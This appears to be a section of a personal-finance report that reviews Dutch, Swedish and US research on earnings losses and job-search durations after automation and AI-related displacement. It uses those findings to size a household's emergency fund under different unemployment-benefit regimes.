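*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft, sets out the method in detail. "Automation costs" in the Dutch survey are payments to outside suppliers for systems such as self-service checkouts, warehouse equipment and automated customer service. They average 0.44% of a firm's other costs, or about €1,000 per worker. The survey does not record which technology a firm bought.

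Firms tend to automate in bursts. Bessen and colleagues count a year as a "spike" if it meets this condition:

**automation costs that year ÷ the firm's average yearly costs ≥ 3 × the firm's usual share**

The usual share is the firm's average over all its other years. A firm that normally spends 0.3% of its costs on automation has a spike in a year when it spends 0.9%. Between 2000 and 2016, 29% of the 35,567 firms had at least one spike, and most of those had only one. In an older version of the paper, *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019), average spending is about €1,900 per worker in a spike year and €440 in the years around it. A firm that spends steadily, or builds its own systems, may never have a spike, so the study misses some gradual automation.

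Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that had an automation spike with workers at firms that had one at least five years later and had not yet automated in the years being compared. They did not use workers at firms with no spike because firms with spikes were adding staff about 2 percentage points a year faster, so their workers would probably have fared differently even without automation.

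The comparison works only if the timing of a spike is close to random for the workers. Bessen and colleagues tried to predict the timing from each firm's size, pay and staff, and did only 4% to 5% better than guessing.

The main analysis covers only incumbents, meaning people who had worked at their firm for at least three years before the spike. It matched about 100,000 incumbents at firms that automated between 2003 and 2011 with about 900,000 others who worked in the same sector and had earned similar pay in each of the previous three years.

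### A loss that grows each year

| Year | Average loss, as a share of annual pay before the spike |
|---|---|
| Year of the spike | 1% |
| Second year | 1.5% |
| Third year | 2% |
| Fourth year | 2.5% |
| Fifth year | 3% |
| Total | 10% |

The total in the 2020 draft comes to about €4,000 per incumbent. The 2019 version had 11%, and the published one has 9%.

The loss grows because more people leave each year. In the fifth year, 12.5% of the incumbents still at an automating firm left, compared with 8.8% at firms that automated later. The records do not show who resigned and who lost their job.

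Over the five years, incumbents at automating firms spent about 13 more days out of work than the comparison group, which averaged 82 days. Most of the incumbents' time out of work was therefore unrelated to the spike.

Daily pay did not clearly fall, and the 2019 draft found no clear fall for either leavers or stayers when it looked at them separately. Bessen and colleagues therefore attribute the lost income to days without work. But the workers earned an average of €149 a day, so 13 days without work cost them about €1,900, less than half of the €4,000. A fall of about 1% in daily pay would account for the rest, and may have been too small for the study to detect.

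Workers over 50 lost the most, about 3% of their pay in an average year, compared with between 1.3% and 2.1% for younger groups, though most of these differences could be due to chance. The over-50s were no more likely to leave, but spent longer out of work when they did. The share of all incumbents in early retirement rose from about 1.7% to 2%. Workers with less than three years at the firm had no detectable loss, perhaps because firms had hired some of them with the new systems in mind.

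Bessen and colleagues ran the same test on spikes in computer spending and found no loss of earnings. This suggests that the losses come from automation specifically rather than from large technology purchases in general.

### From the average worker to the one who left

A loss of 10% of a year's pay is an average over everyone who was at the firm when it automated. Most of them either stayed or would have left anyway. Someone deciding how much to save needs to know what happened to the people who left because of the automation, here called extra leavers. A rough estimate comes from assigning all the extra days without work to them:

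**days without work per extra leaver = extra days per incumbent ÷ extra leavers as a share of incumbents**

The 2020 draft does not give the total number of extra leavers. *Automation* (2020), a report for policymakers by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, uses the 2019 estimates and puts the total at "less than 13%" of incumbents over five years, with 18 extra days without work per incumbent. Dividing 18 by 0.13 gives 138 days per extra leaver, or about four and a half months.

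The true share may be well below 13%. BenefitsPRO's *higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019), a trade-press article about the first draft, gives 8.5%. The leaving rates in the September 2019 draft also suggest a lower share. The gap between the two groups' rates was 2.1 percentage points in the first year and 3.6 in the fifth. If it widened steadily, about 9% more of the original incumbents would have left by the end of the fifth year. Adding up the yearly gaps would overstate the share, because each year's rate applies only to the people who are still there.

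| Extra days per incumbent | Extra leavers | Days per extra leaver | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (2019 estimate) | 13% | 138 | 4.5 |
| 18 (2019 estimate) | 8.5% | 212 | 7.0 |
| 13 (2020 estimate) | 13% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 13 (2020 estimate) | 8.5% | 153 | 5.0 |

The range is about three to seven months if the study counted calendar days, or about five to ten months if it counted working days. Average annual pay divided by average daily pay gives about 261 days, roughly the number of weekdays in a year, which suggests that the study may have counted working days.

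These figures assume, among other things, that only the extra leavers lost days of work. Some people who would have left anyway for a new job may instead have left early without one. The lost days would then be spread over more people, and the figure for each extra leaver would be too high. On the other hand, the count ended after five years, when people were still leaving at a raised rate. Many late leavers would still have been out of work at that point, and the count left out the rest of their time without work, which makes the figure too low.

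The estimate is also an average, and the days out of work were probably spread unevenly among the extra leavers. If half of them went straight into new jobs, an average of 138 days means the other half spent nine months out of work. A few of the days belong to people who retired early and were not looking for work. Early retirement does not explain the result, because the 2019 draft found a loss of about the same size among workers under 55.

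The 2019 draft's average loss of 10.7% of a year's pay per incumbent can be divided among the extra leavers in the same way. If the stayers lost nothing, each extra leaver lost 82% of a year's pay, or about $49,000 over five years on a $60,000 salary. With the lower count of leavers, the loss is about $75,500 each. The Pennsylvania averages imply about $88,000, so automation looks much milder than a mass layoff mainly because the Dutch average includes everyone who kept their jobs. If stayers' pay also fell slightly, the loss per leaver would be smaller.

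Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings, or €600 of the €4,000, even though Dutch unemployment benefit paid 75% of previous pay for the first two months and 70% after that, up to a ceiling. It could last up to 38 months. The ceiling alone can hardly explain the gap. Some leavers had probably resigned and so could not claim, and the benefit would not replace a small pay cut for someone still in work. A household that plans around the official replacement rate may therefore receive much less than it expects.

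### Swedish occupations in decline

An occupation can shrink throughout a worker's career, much longer than the year that a firm's spending spike lasts. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed 877,324 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985. They used tax and employment registers to add up each person's earnings and years in work from 1986 to 2013.

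They defined a declining occupation as one that lost more than a quarter of its jobs in the United States between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures because the American list of occupations was more detailed than the Swedish one available after 1990. It separates typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Using American figures also avoids measuring both the decline and its effects with the same Swedish data. About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and clothing seamstresses.

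Edin and colleagues compared people whose occupations declined with people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings whose occupations did not. Their second main comparison also accounted for the type of occupation, the industry and how fast forecasters in the 1980s expected the occupation to grow.

| Effect of starting in a declining occupation | Compared with similar people | Compared with similar people in similar work |
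|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | −5% | −2% |
| Time in work | −6 months | −2 months |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 | −11 points | −4.5 points |
| Total earnings, lowest-paid third | −11% | −8% |
| Time in work, lowest-paid third | −17 months | −14 months |

Neither comparison is clearly better. The first may reflect other differences between, say, factory and office work. The second removes more of those differences, but the employment gap it examines is smaller: employment in declining occupations fell by about a fifth relative to the others, compared with about a third in the first. The two-month loss of work in the second comparison could be due to chance.

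The losses of 2% to 5% are shares of everything a person earned in 28 years. The average loss equaled between 1.1 and 2.1 years of pay at the starting level. For someone who started on $60,000, that would be $67,000 to $126,000 in total, or about $2,400 to $4,500 a year.

Much of this loss was probably pay growth that people missed, not a fall from what they had earned before. Pay in Sweden rose substantially over the period, and new technology probably raised the pay of many people in the comparison group. Edin and colleagues argue that their estimates therefore overstate how much worse off the decline left people. The estimates could also understate the loss, because workers who leave a shrinking occupation may crowd into similar ones and hold down pay there, which would leave the comparison group worse off too. When Edin and colleagues left out the groups of occupations where this was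 most likely, the estimated loss rose only slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

Not all of the occupations declined because of technology, but the losses were about the same when Edin and colleagues looked only at declines clearly linked to technology.

### The lowest earners in each occupation

The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost 8% to 11% of their career earnings, equal to three or four years of starting pay. The highest-paid third lost little or nothing.

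Edin and colleagues found that the least skilled workers in shrinking occupations lost the most, whereas a simple economic model predicts the opposite. Suppose demand for typists falls and they can all become cashiers at no cost. The best typists should lose the most, because they give up a skill that paid well and may be only average cashiers, while the worst typists have little to lose by switching. Edin and colleagues suggest that switching does have a cost, which is higher for people whom employers are less keen to hire. A good typist may find work as a cashier within weeks, while a poor one may search for months in either occupation.

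Unemployment records fit that explanation. Between 1992 and 2013, the lowest-paid third of workers in declining occupations spent about 63 more days registered as unemployed than similar workers in other occupations, and ten more days in state retraining. But unemployment and retraining account for only about 22% of the work they lost. The rest may have been job searches without benefits, private training or time outside the labour force. If so, unemployment figures would leave out most of the time these people went without pay.

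The study also doesn't show how the 14 to 17 months were spread over the 28 years. One person might have had a month between jobs every couple of years, which a modest fund could cover if there was time to refill it. Another might have worked without a break until 2009 and then not at all for more than a year. The second pattern may be fairly common, since the yearly losses were largest in the deep recession of the early 1990s and in the late 2000s.

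People who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost slightly more working time, four to eight months on average. About half of the loss came from retiring earlier.

### What slowness changes

When work declines slowly, employers can often shrink by not replacing people who leave. In the Swedish sample, only 29% of workers were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, so a large occupation could shrink a lot through ordinary turnover. In the Dutch firms, only about 2% more of the incumbents left in the year of the spike, far fewer than in a mass layoff. With fewer people looking for the same kind of job in the same town, each has a better chance of finding one.

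The policymakers' report roughly estimates that automation spikes led about 1% of Dutch incumbents a year to leave their employer. About 9% of incumbents each year were at a firm with a spike, and at most 13% of those left because of it over the next five years. By comparison, employers in economic trouble displaced about 4% of workers a year in both the Netherlands and the United States.

A slow decline also gives people time to save and look for other work, but that helps only if they notice it. A Dutch worker probably could not have predicted the year of a spike, since even the firm's own records were a poor guide to it. But a large automation project is hard to miss once it starts, and the risk of leaving was higher in the fifth year than in the first. Many workers therefore had several years to prepare, if they understood that keeping their job in the first year did not mean they were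 safe.

However, a slow loss of income may never count as a job loss, so workers may get neither severance pay nor unemployment benefit. The Swedish workers lost 1% to 2% of their time in work but 2% to 5% of their earnings, so at least part of the loss came from earning less while employed.

Pay can also stall for workers who stay at a firm after it automates, depending on the firm. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms* compares multinationals with domestic firms, which operate in one country. By the fourth year after automating, multinationals had lost 24% more of their long-serving workers than they otherwise would have, but those who stayed were paid 1.6% more than comparable workers. At domestic firms, the extra loss was about 11%, and those who stayed were paid about 1.4% less than comparable workers. Opposite changes like these could cancel out in an average, which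 may be one reason Bessen and colleagues saw no clear change in daily pay.

The household in the earlier examples takes home $6,000 a month and spends $5,000. If its pay falls 3% behind, it has $180 less each month. It can still cover its spending without drawing on savings, but saving $15,000 takes about 18 months instead of 15. A large cut in hours would do more damage, as the earlier example showed. The Dutch records count days, not hours, so such a cut would appear in them only as lower daily pay.

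### Job protection and benefits

Workers in the Netherlands left gradually partly because of the law. Temporary contracts could last no more than three years for most of the period, so nearly all the incumbents had permanent contracts, which made them expensive to dismiss. Bessen and colleagues give this as one explanation, along with the time it takes to get new systems working. An employer with the same technology and weaker job protection might have cut the same jobs in a month.

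Generous benefits may also have lengthened people's time out of work and protected their later pay, because someone with up to 38 months of benefit can afford to turn down a badly paid job. This is unlikely to be the whole reason daily pay held up, because other researchers using the same records found lasting pay cuts after mass layoffs in the Netherlands.

Edin and colleagues think Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining and helping people find work may have kept losses down, though their less precise estimates for the United States, which has much less of that support, were similarly modest. They are more worried about speed, because the declines they studied took decades and rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster, including skilled ones that the earlier declines mostly spared.

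An American and a Dutch worker who spent equally long out of work would need very different savings. If the only earner in the same household, on $7,800 a month before tax, were out of work for the estimated four and a half months, the benefit at Dutch rates would be at least $5,460 a month, ignoring tax and the ceiling. That is more than the household spends. In Washington State the benefit would be about $3,900 a month, and the household would need about $5,000 in savings to cover the whole spell. In Florida, where benefits total only $3,300, it would need about $19,200.

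## American workers displaced from 2023 to 2025

The Dutch workers who left automating firms spent an estimated three to seven months out of work, but they had stronger job protection and longer benefits than most Americans have. American displacement figures do not separate automation from other causes. The newest, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), come from the January 2026 Displaced Worker Survey and cover jobs lost between January 2023 and December 2025.

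Employers displaced 7.4 million people from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics focuses on the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years, a group that grew by 746,000. About two-thirds of that growth came from workers whose positions were abolished. Their number rose from 967,000 in the bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2024) to 1,477,000. Employers abolish positions for many reasons, so the increase does not prove that automation increased.

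### Who was back in work

Of the 3.3 million long-serving workers, 66.1% had a job in January 2026. Another 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% were out of the labour force, meaning they were neither working nor looking for work.

| Age | In work, January 2026 | Unemployed | Out of the labour force | In work, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% | 74.5% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% | 55.3% |
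| 65 and over | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| All, 20 and over | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 65.7% |

The number of displaced workers rose by more than a quarter between the two surveys, but the shares in work hardly changed. Many of the over-65s had probably retired by choice. That is less likely for people aged 55 to 64, of whom a fifth had left the labour force and another fifth were still looking for work.

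Re-employment varied little by broad occupation, with 65% to 69% of every major group back in work. But 29.5% of displaced office and administrative staff were still looking for a job, compared with 9% of sales staff. Among displaced Black workers, 23.8% were still looking, compared with 17.1% of white workers. The Center for American Progress reports a similar gap among all unemployed people in September 2025, when the median Black woman had been unemployed for 18.5 weeks, about eight weeks longer than the median white man.

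About 45% of the long-serving workers had received written notice that their jobs would end. The bureau found no statistically significant difference between their reemployment rate and that of workers without notice. Notice still gives a household a little time to save. With two months' warning, the household in the earlier examples, which takes home $6,000 a month and spends $5,000, could add $2,000 to its fund.

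### Why the re-employment rate is not a duration

Someone who lost a job in December 2025 had a few weeks to find another before the survey, while someone who lost one in January 2023 had three years. The 66.1% figure combines workers from the whole period, so it does not show how long anyone took to find a new job.

The share of displaced workers who have jobs when surveyed doesn't show how much savings they needed. Suppose that employers displace the same number of people every month, and that everyone finds a new job after exactly a year. A survey covering three years would find 67% in work, because only the people displaced in the last year would still be jobless. The result would be the same if two-thirds of people found a job at once and the rest never did. A year of savings would be enough for everyone in the first case. In the second, most people would need no savings, and a year's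 worth would be far too little for the others.

The average time without work over the three years is 12 months in both cases. This means that the survey can provide a rough average, even though it cannot show how unevenly the time is spread:

**average months without work in the first three years = share not in work at the survey × 36**

This gives about 12 months without work for all the long-serving workers, counting people who retired. For workers aged 25 to 54, few of whom retire, it gives just under ten months, including six and a half spent looking for work.

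These averages may be too high. People probably forget some older job losses, especially if they found work quickly, so recent losses would make up too large a share of the survey. The months counted can also come from more than one spell without work, since people who lose one job are more likely to lose the next.

Interviewers asked displaced workers how long they went without work and whether their benefits ran out, but the bureau left the answers out of its release.

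### Pay in the new job

About 1.9 million of the long-serving workers who had lost full-time jobs were working again, 1.6 million of them full-time for an employer. Among those full-time workers who reported their old pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey.

| New full-time pay compared with the old job | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| At least 20% lower | 27% |
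| Lower, by less than 20% | 24% |
| The same, or higher by less than 20% | 26% |
| At least 20% higher | 23% |

The other 18% of those back in work had part-time jobs, were self-employed or worked unpaid in a family business. Of everyone who had lost a full-time job and was working again, including this 18%, only about 40% had a full-time job that matched their old pay.

A 20% cut in take-home pay would leave the example household with $4,800 a month, $200 less than it spends. Unless it reduced its spending, it would have to keep drawing on savings after the job search ended. More than a quarter of the people who moved from one full-time job to another took a cut at least that large.

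The survey compares new pay with old pay, not with what people would have earned if they had kept their jobs, so it leaves out the missed raises that made up much of the loss in Pennsylvania. The bureau also doesn't mention adjusting for inflation. Pay and prices rose unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, which made it easier to match an old salary in dollars. That may explain part of the fall from 62% to 49%, though weaker demand for workers could have the same effect.

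### Unemployment in November 2026

More recent figures come from the monthly household survey, which covers everyone who is unemployed, including people who resigned and people looking for their first job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026) compares November 2026 with November 2025, which is the right comparison because the figures are not seasonally adjusted.

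| Time unemployed so far | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Full-time, 2025 | Full-time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, in weeks | 10.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Mean, in weeks | 23.7 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 30.7 |
| 27 weeks or more | 25.2% | 29.1% | 27.5% | 32.4% |
| 52 weeks or more | 15.4% | 17.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |

The full-time columns cover people who want full-time work, so they describe most displaced workers better. All the figures measure spells still in progress, not completed ones.

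The number of people unemployed for 27 weeks or more barely changed, from 1.86 million to 1.88 million. Total unemployment fell by 954,000, almost entirely among people who had been looking for less than 15 weeks. The median search length rose mainly because there were fewer new job seekers.

These durations leave out many people who are short of work. In October 2026, 6 million people wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, mostly because they had not looked for one in the past four weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Another 4.8 million, up 339,000 from September, were working part time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find full-time work. A worker whose job is disappearing gradually may work part time for months before becoming unemployed.

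### How long a search lasts from start to finish

Job-finding rates come closer to what a saver needs. About three-quarters of the households in each monthly survey were also in the previous month's survey, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics can count how many unemployed people have found work since then. An average of 1.7 million people moved from unemployment to work each month from January to May 2026, according to *Labor Force Flows Unemployed to Employed* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. With roughly 7 million people unemployed, the job-finding rate was about 25% a month. That rate is probably too high for someone whose position no longer exists, because it includes people who returned to their old jobs after a temporary layoff.

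People who have already been looking for work for a long time are much less likely to find it in a given month. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*, reported that an average of 14.3% of those unemployed for 27 weeks or more found work each month in the year to July 2026. The rate was higher in 2022, when employers were short of workers, but about the same in 2016 and 2017. If it stayed at 14.3%, about 40% of these people would still be without work six months later.

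Neither rate is specific to people who lost a job permanently. They made up 1.75 million of the unemployed in September 2026, according to FRED's *Unemployment Level* (2026). The trade publication Multi-Housing News' *2025 Employment Update* (2026) gives a breakdown by time unemployed from around the end of 2025, which allows a rough estimate of completed spells.

If the same number of people lose their jobs every week, fewer people will be in their 20th week of unemployment than in their second only because some have left unemployment in between. Dividing the number of people in each duration group by the number of weeks it spans therefore shows roughly how many spells last that long.

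| Weeks unemployed so far | Share of permanent job losers | Share per week | Compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 24.1% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 5–14 | 29.0% | 2.9% | 60% |
| 15–26 | 19.7% | 1.6% | 34% |
| 27 or more | 27.3% | | |

About 60% of spells of unemployment reach ten weeks and about a third reach 21 weeks, the midpoints of their duration groups. The median spell is therefore about three months. If people keep leaving unemployment at the same pace, about a quarter of spells last more than six months. At O'Trakoun's rate after that, about one in ten people would still be without work after a year. People in each of the first five weeks of unemployment make up about 4.8% of the total, so the average spell is about 21 weeks (100 ÷ 4.8), or nearly five months. Horrigan's calculation for 1979 used much the same method.

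These estimates leave out people who go straight from one job to another, so the typical displaced worker may spend less time unemployed. But a spell of unemployment also ends when someone stops looking for work, even though that person still has no pay. This probably explains much of the difference between the average of nearly five months here and almost ten months for 25-to-54-year-olds in the displaced-worker survey, which includes people who have stopped looking and people who have since lost another job. The five-month figure is a better guide to the length of one job search, while the ten-month figure is a better guide to the total time without work over three years.

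Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) point out in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment* that the survey measures how long people have been looking for work, not how long they have been jobless. Someone who started looking two months before a layoff may therefore overstate their time out of work by two months.

### Long searches with few layoffs

There has been no wave of layoffs since 2023, although a rise in unemployment usually begins with one. Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that the recent rise in long-term unemployment came almost entirely from people leaving unemployment more slowly, mainly because fewer were finding jobs. In October 2026, 1.56 million people, only about 1% of those in work, moved from work into unemployment, according to FRED's *Labor Force Flows Employed to Unemployed* (2026).

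In an interview on the Richmond Fed's *The Rise in Long-Term Unemployment* (2026), Borovičková explained that unemployment can rise because more people enter it or because fewer leave it, and that the recent problem has been fewer people leaving.

Job searches can get longer without the unemployment rate changing. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs each month and a third of the unemployed find work each month. The average search takes three months, and 300 people are unemployed at any time. If layoffs drop to 75 a month and the job-finding rate drops to a quarter, 300 people are still unemployed, but the average search takes four months. Each worker is less likely to need an emergency fund, but those who lose their jobs need it to last longer.

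Borovičková and Macaluso found that people in their first five weeks of unemployment were still finding jobs at a reasonably good rate, while the rate for those past 27 weeks had fallen more steeply. They say this gap had previously widened only in recessions. A fund large enough for a typical search may therefore still be adequate, but one meant to cover an unusually long search may need to be larger than it was a few years ago. Workers in occupations exposed to AI account for at most about a third of the fall in job-finding.

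Long job searches were becoming more common well before 2023. *Still looking* (Goodman-Bacon and Wozniak, 2025) reports that less than 0.25% of the labour force had been unemployed for more than 26 weeks during the economic expansions of the 1950s and 1960s. In July 2026 the share was 1%, a 13-month low.

Goodman-Bacon and Wozniak think the best explanations involve how people look for work, though they describe these explanations as far from complete. Between 1980 and the 2010s, the number of jobs a typical unemployed worker applied for each month rose from 2.7 to 7. Employers now need more time to read applications, and applicants with several chances may turn down a poor offer. Wider differences in pay also give people more reason to wait for a better one.

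Hiring was still weak at the end of 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because the labour force had shrunk by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One month's job figures are unreliable, and the first estimate for October was a gain of 165,000, but a falling unemployment rate does not by itself show that jobs have become easier to find.

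### When unemployment benefits run out

Nearly four in ten people use up their unemployment benefits before they find a job, according to Horsley's NPR report *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (2026). A smaller share of permanent job losers, an estimated quarter, are still looking after six months. One reason for the difference is that benefits often end before six months. The Center for American Progress counted 16 states where they last for fewer than 26 weeks. Another may be that people who find work within a week or two never claim benefits, so a higher share of those who do claim have long searches.

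Benefits are often low as well. By the same organisation's count, the replacement rate is below 50% in 33 states and Washington, D.C. California pays at most $450 a week, according to Stocktonia (2026), a local news site. The sole earner in the example household made $1,800 a week before tax, so California's maximum would replace 25% of those earnings.

The household's $15,000 in savings would therefore last much longer in some states than in others. The last column below uses the rough estimates for permanent job losers.

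| State | Weekly benefit | Months until the household runs short | Job losers still unemployed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 3.7 | Over 40% |
| California | $450 | 4.9 | About a third |
| Washington | $900 | 7.7 | About a fifth |

In Florida and Washington, the benefits end first, and the household then lives on its remaining savings. In California, the savings run out first, which would leave the household about $1,950 a month in benefits to cover $5,000 of spending. It would be in financial trouble before it showed up in any count of people who had exhausted their benefits.

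## Workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI

The general figures for 2023 to 2025 do not show whether people who lose a job to technology search longer than people whose employer ran short of orders. Goldman Sachs economists studied this twice in 2026, first using data going back four decades and then looking at the first Americans to lose jobs that AI can partly do. Both times they found that the search took about a month longer.

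### Forty years of jobs lost to technology

In their April 2026 study, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used the National Longitudinal Surveys, which follow the same Americans for much of their lives. The study covered more than 20,000 people in two groups, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. Mei and Rindels first identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs elsewhere and people who never lost one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*).

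This method classifies layoffs by occupation rather than by cause, so a typist whose employer went bankrupt would count as displaced by technology. The distinction matters less to a saver than it might seem, because the typist still has to look for work in a shrinking occupation.

| Outcome, after inflation | Workers displaced by technology |
|---|---|
| Time to find a new job | About a month longer than other displaced workers |
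| Pay on re-employment | Loss more than 3% larger than for other displaced workers |
| Earnings growth over ten years | 5 points lower than for other displaced workers |
| Earnings growth over ten years | Nearly 10 points lower than for people never displaced |

The 10-point gap probably overstates the cost of a layoff, because it comes from the kind of comparison that Krolikowski criticised in the Pennsylvania estimates. The 5-point gap is a better measure of how much technology adds to that cost. On a $60,000 salary, it equals about $3,000 a year by the tenth year.

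Workers displaced by technology took only a small pay cut when they first found new jobs. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that other displaced workers lost almost no pay on re-employment, so the loss for those displaced by technology was only a little over 3%, compared with 12% in Stevens's study. Most of the damage in the Goldman study came later, as pay grew more slowly and the risk of becoming unemployed again stayed high. Mei and Rindels found that people tended to move into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and interpersonal skills.

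The household in the earlier examples spends $5,000 a month, so an extra month of job searching takes $5,000 from its savings if it has no other income. In Washington State, unemployment benefits reduce that to about $1,100 a month until they run out.

### Recessions, age and retraining

Recessions added about three weeks to the extra time that technology-displaced workers spent unemployed, bringing it to more than seven weeks. They also added 5 percentage points each to the extra risk of becoming unemployed again and the extra risk of leaving the labour force. The example household spends about $8,000 in seven weeks. These extra weeks are in addition to the longer job searches that everyone faces in a recession.

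Layoffs due to automation may also be more likely in recessions. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved such layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank estimates that AI could displace about 9% of workers, up from its earlier estimate of 6% to 7% over ten years. There has been no wave of AI layoffs so far, and Goldman expects the current market, in which employers hire few people and lay off few, to last another year (Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, workers can infer little about their risk in the next recession from a year with few layoffs, and a fund sized for the present job market may be too small when they need it.

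Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over the decade as other workers displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily, often moving into more analytical work. Workers who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because fewer of their skills were specific to it. But people displaced between ages 25 and 35 built up less wealth than they otherwise would have, largely because they bought homes later.

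Members of the group born in the 1980s were in their mid-forties or younger in 2026. The study's findings about losing a job in one's fifties therefore come entirely from the older group, whose members mostly faced earlier technologies.

People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace reports that they tended to move into jobs that needed more advanced skills and were less exposed to later automation. Some of this difference may come from advantages they had before the course, since people with savings or a working partner can more easily afford to retrain.

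The wage gain alone would rarely pay for a long course. On a $60,000 salary, a gain of 2 percentage points is worth $1,200 a year by the tenth year, or about $6,600 over the decade if it builds up steadily. The example household would spend $30,000 during six months of full-time study without other income. The course is a better investment for someone who would have been out of work for those months anyway, and the lower risk of another job loss may be worth more than the extra pay.

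### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or change. In October 2026, Mei used this measure to study more than 15,000 people in the Displaced Worker Survey who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The general figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the same survey.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports these differences between workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 and other displaced workers:

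| Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs | Difference from other displaced workers |
|---|---|
| Time to find a new job, all ages | About a month longer |
| Time to return to full-time work, 35 and over | About five weeks longer |
| Time to return to full-time work, under 35 | About three weeks longer |
| Chance of still being unemployed after a year | About 10 percentage points higher |

Younger workers also passed through fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work, and were less likely to need a second job alongside it.

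The last row of the table is the most important for an emergency fund and the least certain. By the rough estimate in the previous section, about one in ten people who permanently lose a job and become unemployed are still without work a year later. Another 10 percentage points would double that to one in five. But the survey took place in January 2026, so of the people who lost a job in 2025, only those who lost it at the very start of the year could have been out of work for a full year. The 10-point figure must be based on a small number of people, on a projection, or partly on earlier job losses.

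The estimate of an extra month may be uncertain for a similar reason, since many people who lost a job exposed to AI in late 2025 were still looking for work in January. If the estimate counts only completed searches, it leaves out the longest ones.

A small group with very long searches could account for both figures. If nine in ten workers found a job as quickly as they would have otherwise and the tenth took nine months longer, the average search would lengthen by 0.9 months, and the share still unemployed after a year could rise by up to 10 percentage points.

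### Moving from one exposed job to another

Lichtenberg also reports that the new job tends to be exposed to AI, which is unsurprising because a customer service agent's experience matters most to employers who need customer service agents. If AI did contribute to the first layoff, it could also threaten the next job, perhaps before the worker has rebuilt the fund.

The chance of at least one more job loss over several years is:

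**chance of another job loss = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years**

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of losing a job is 3% in an ordinary occupation and 6% in an exposed one. In the first section's example, a household whose take-home pay fell by 12% needed about four and a half years to refill its $15,000 fund. The chance of losing another job in that time would be 13% in the ordinary occupation and 24% in the exposed one.

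Workers may also get less severance and unemployment benefit in a second spell of unemployment. They have had little time in the new job to build up severance, and both the months without work and the lower pay can reduce their unemployment benefit. Jarosch found that, even without AI, people who lose a secure job tend to move into less secure ones.

An exposed job may still be a reasonable choice, because the employer may not cut it and refusing every exposed job could make the search much longer. A worker who accepts one has good reason to rebuild the fund before increasing other spending.

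### Does academic research support Goldman's findings?

The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on how long displaced workers search for a new job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss. They used a near-complete collection of online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, and compared this growth with the change in displaced workers' pay after they lost their jobs.

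Displaced workers from the occupations that had changed fastest took the largest pay cuts. In a summary of the paper, also called *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska attribute this pattern to workers who left those occupations. They argue that employers were still hiring in the old occupations but wanted new skills, so displaced workers who lacked them took lower-paid jobs where their existing skills were still useful.

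Someone who loses an AI-exposed job may protect their pay by staying in the same occupation, but could then be laid off again. Changing occupations may reduce that risk but lead to a lasting pay cut. Learning new skills could avoid both problems, but the household needs money to live on while they train.

Braxton and Taska's result supports Goldman's finding that losing a job in a changing occupation costs more, whatever the reason for the layoff. They did not measure whether technology had caused the layoffs. A bookkeeper who loses a job in an ordinary company closure would still have trouble finding work if all the other employers now require software the bookkeeper has never used.

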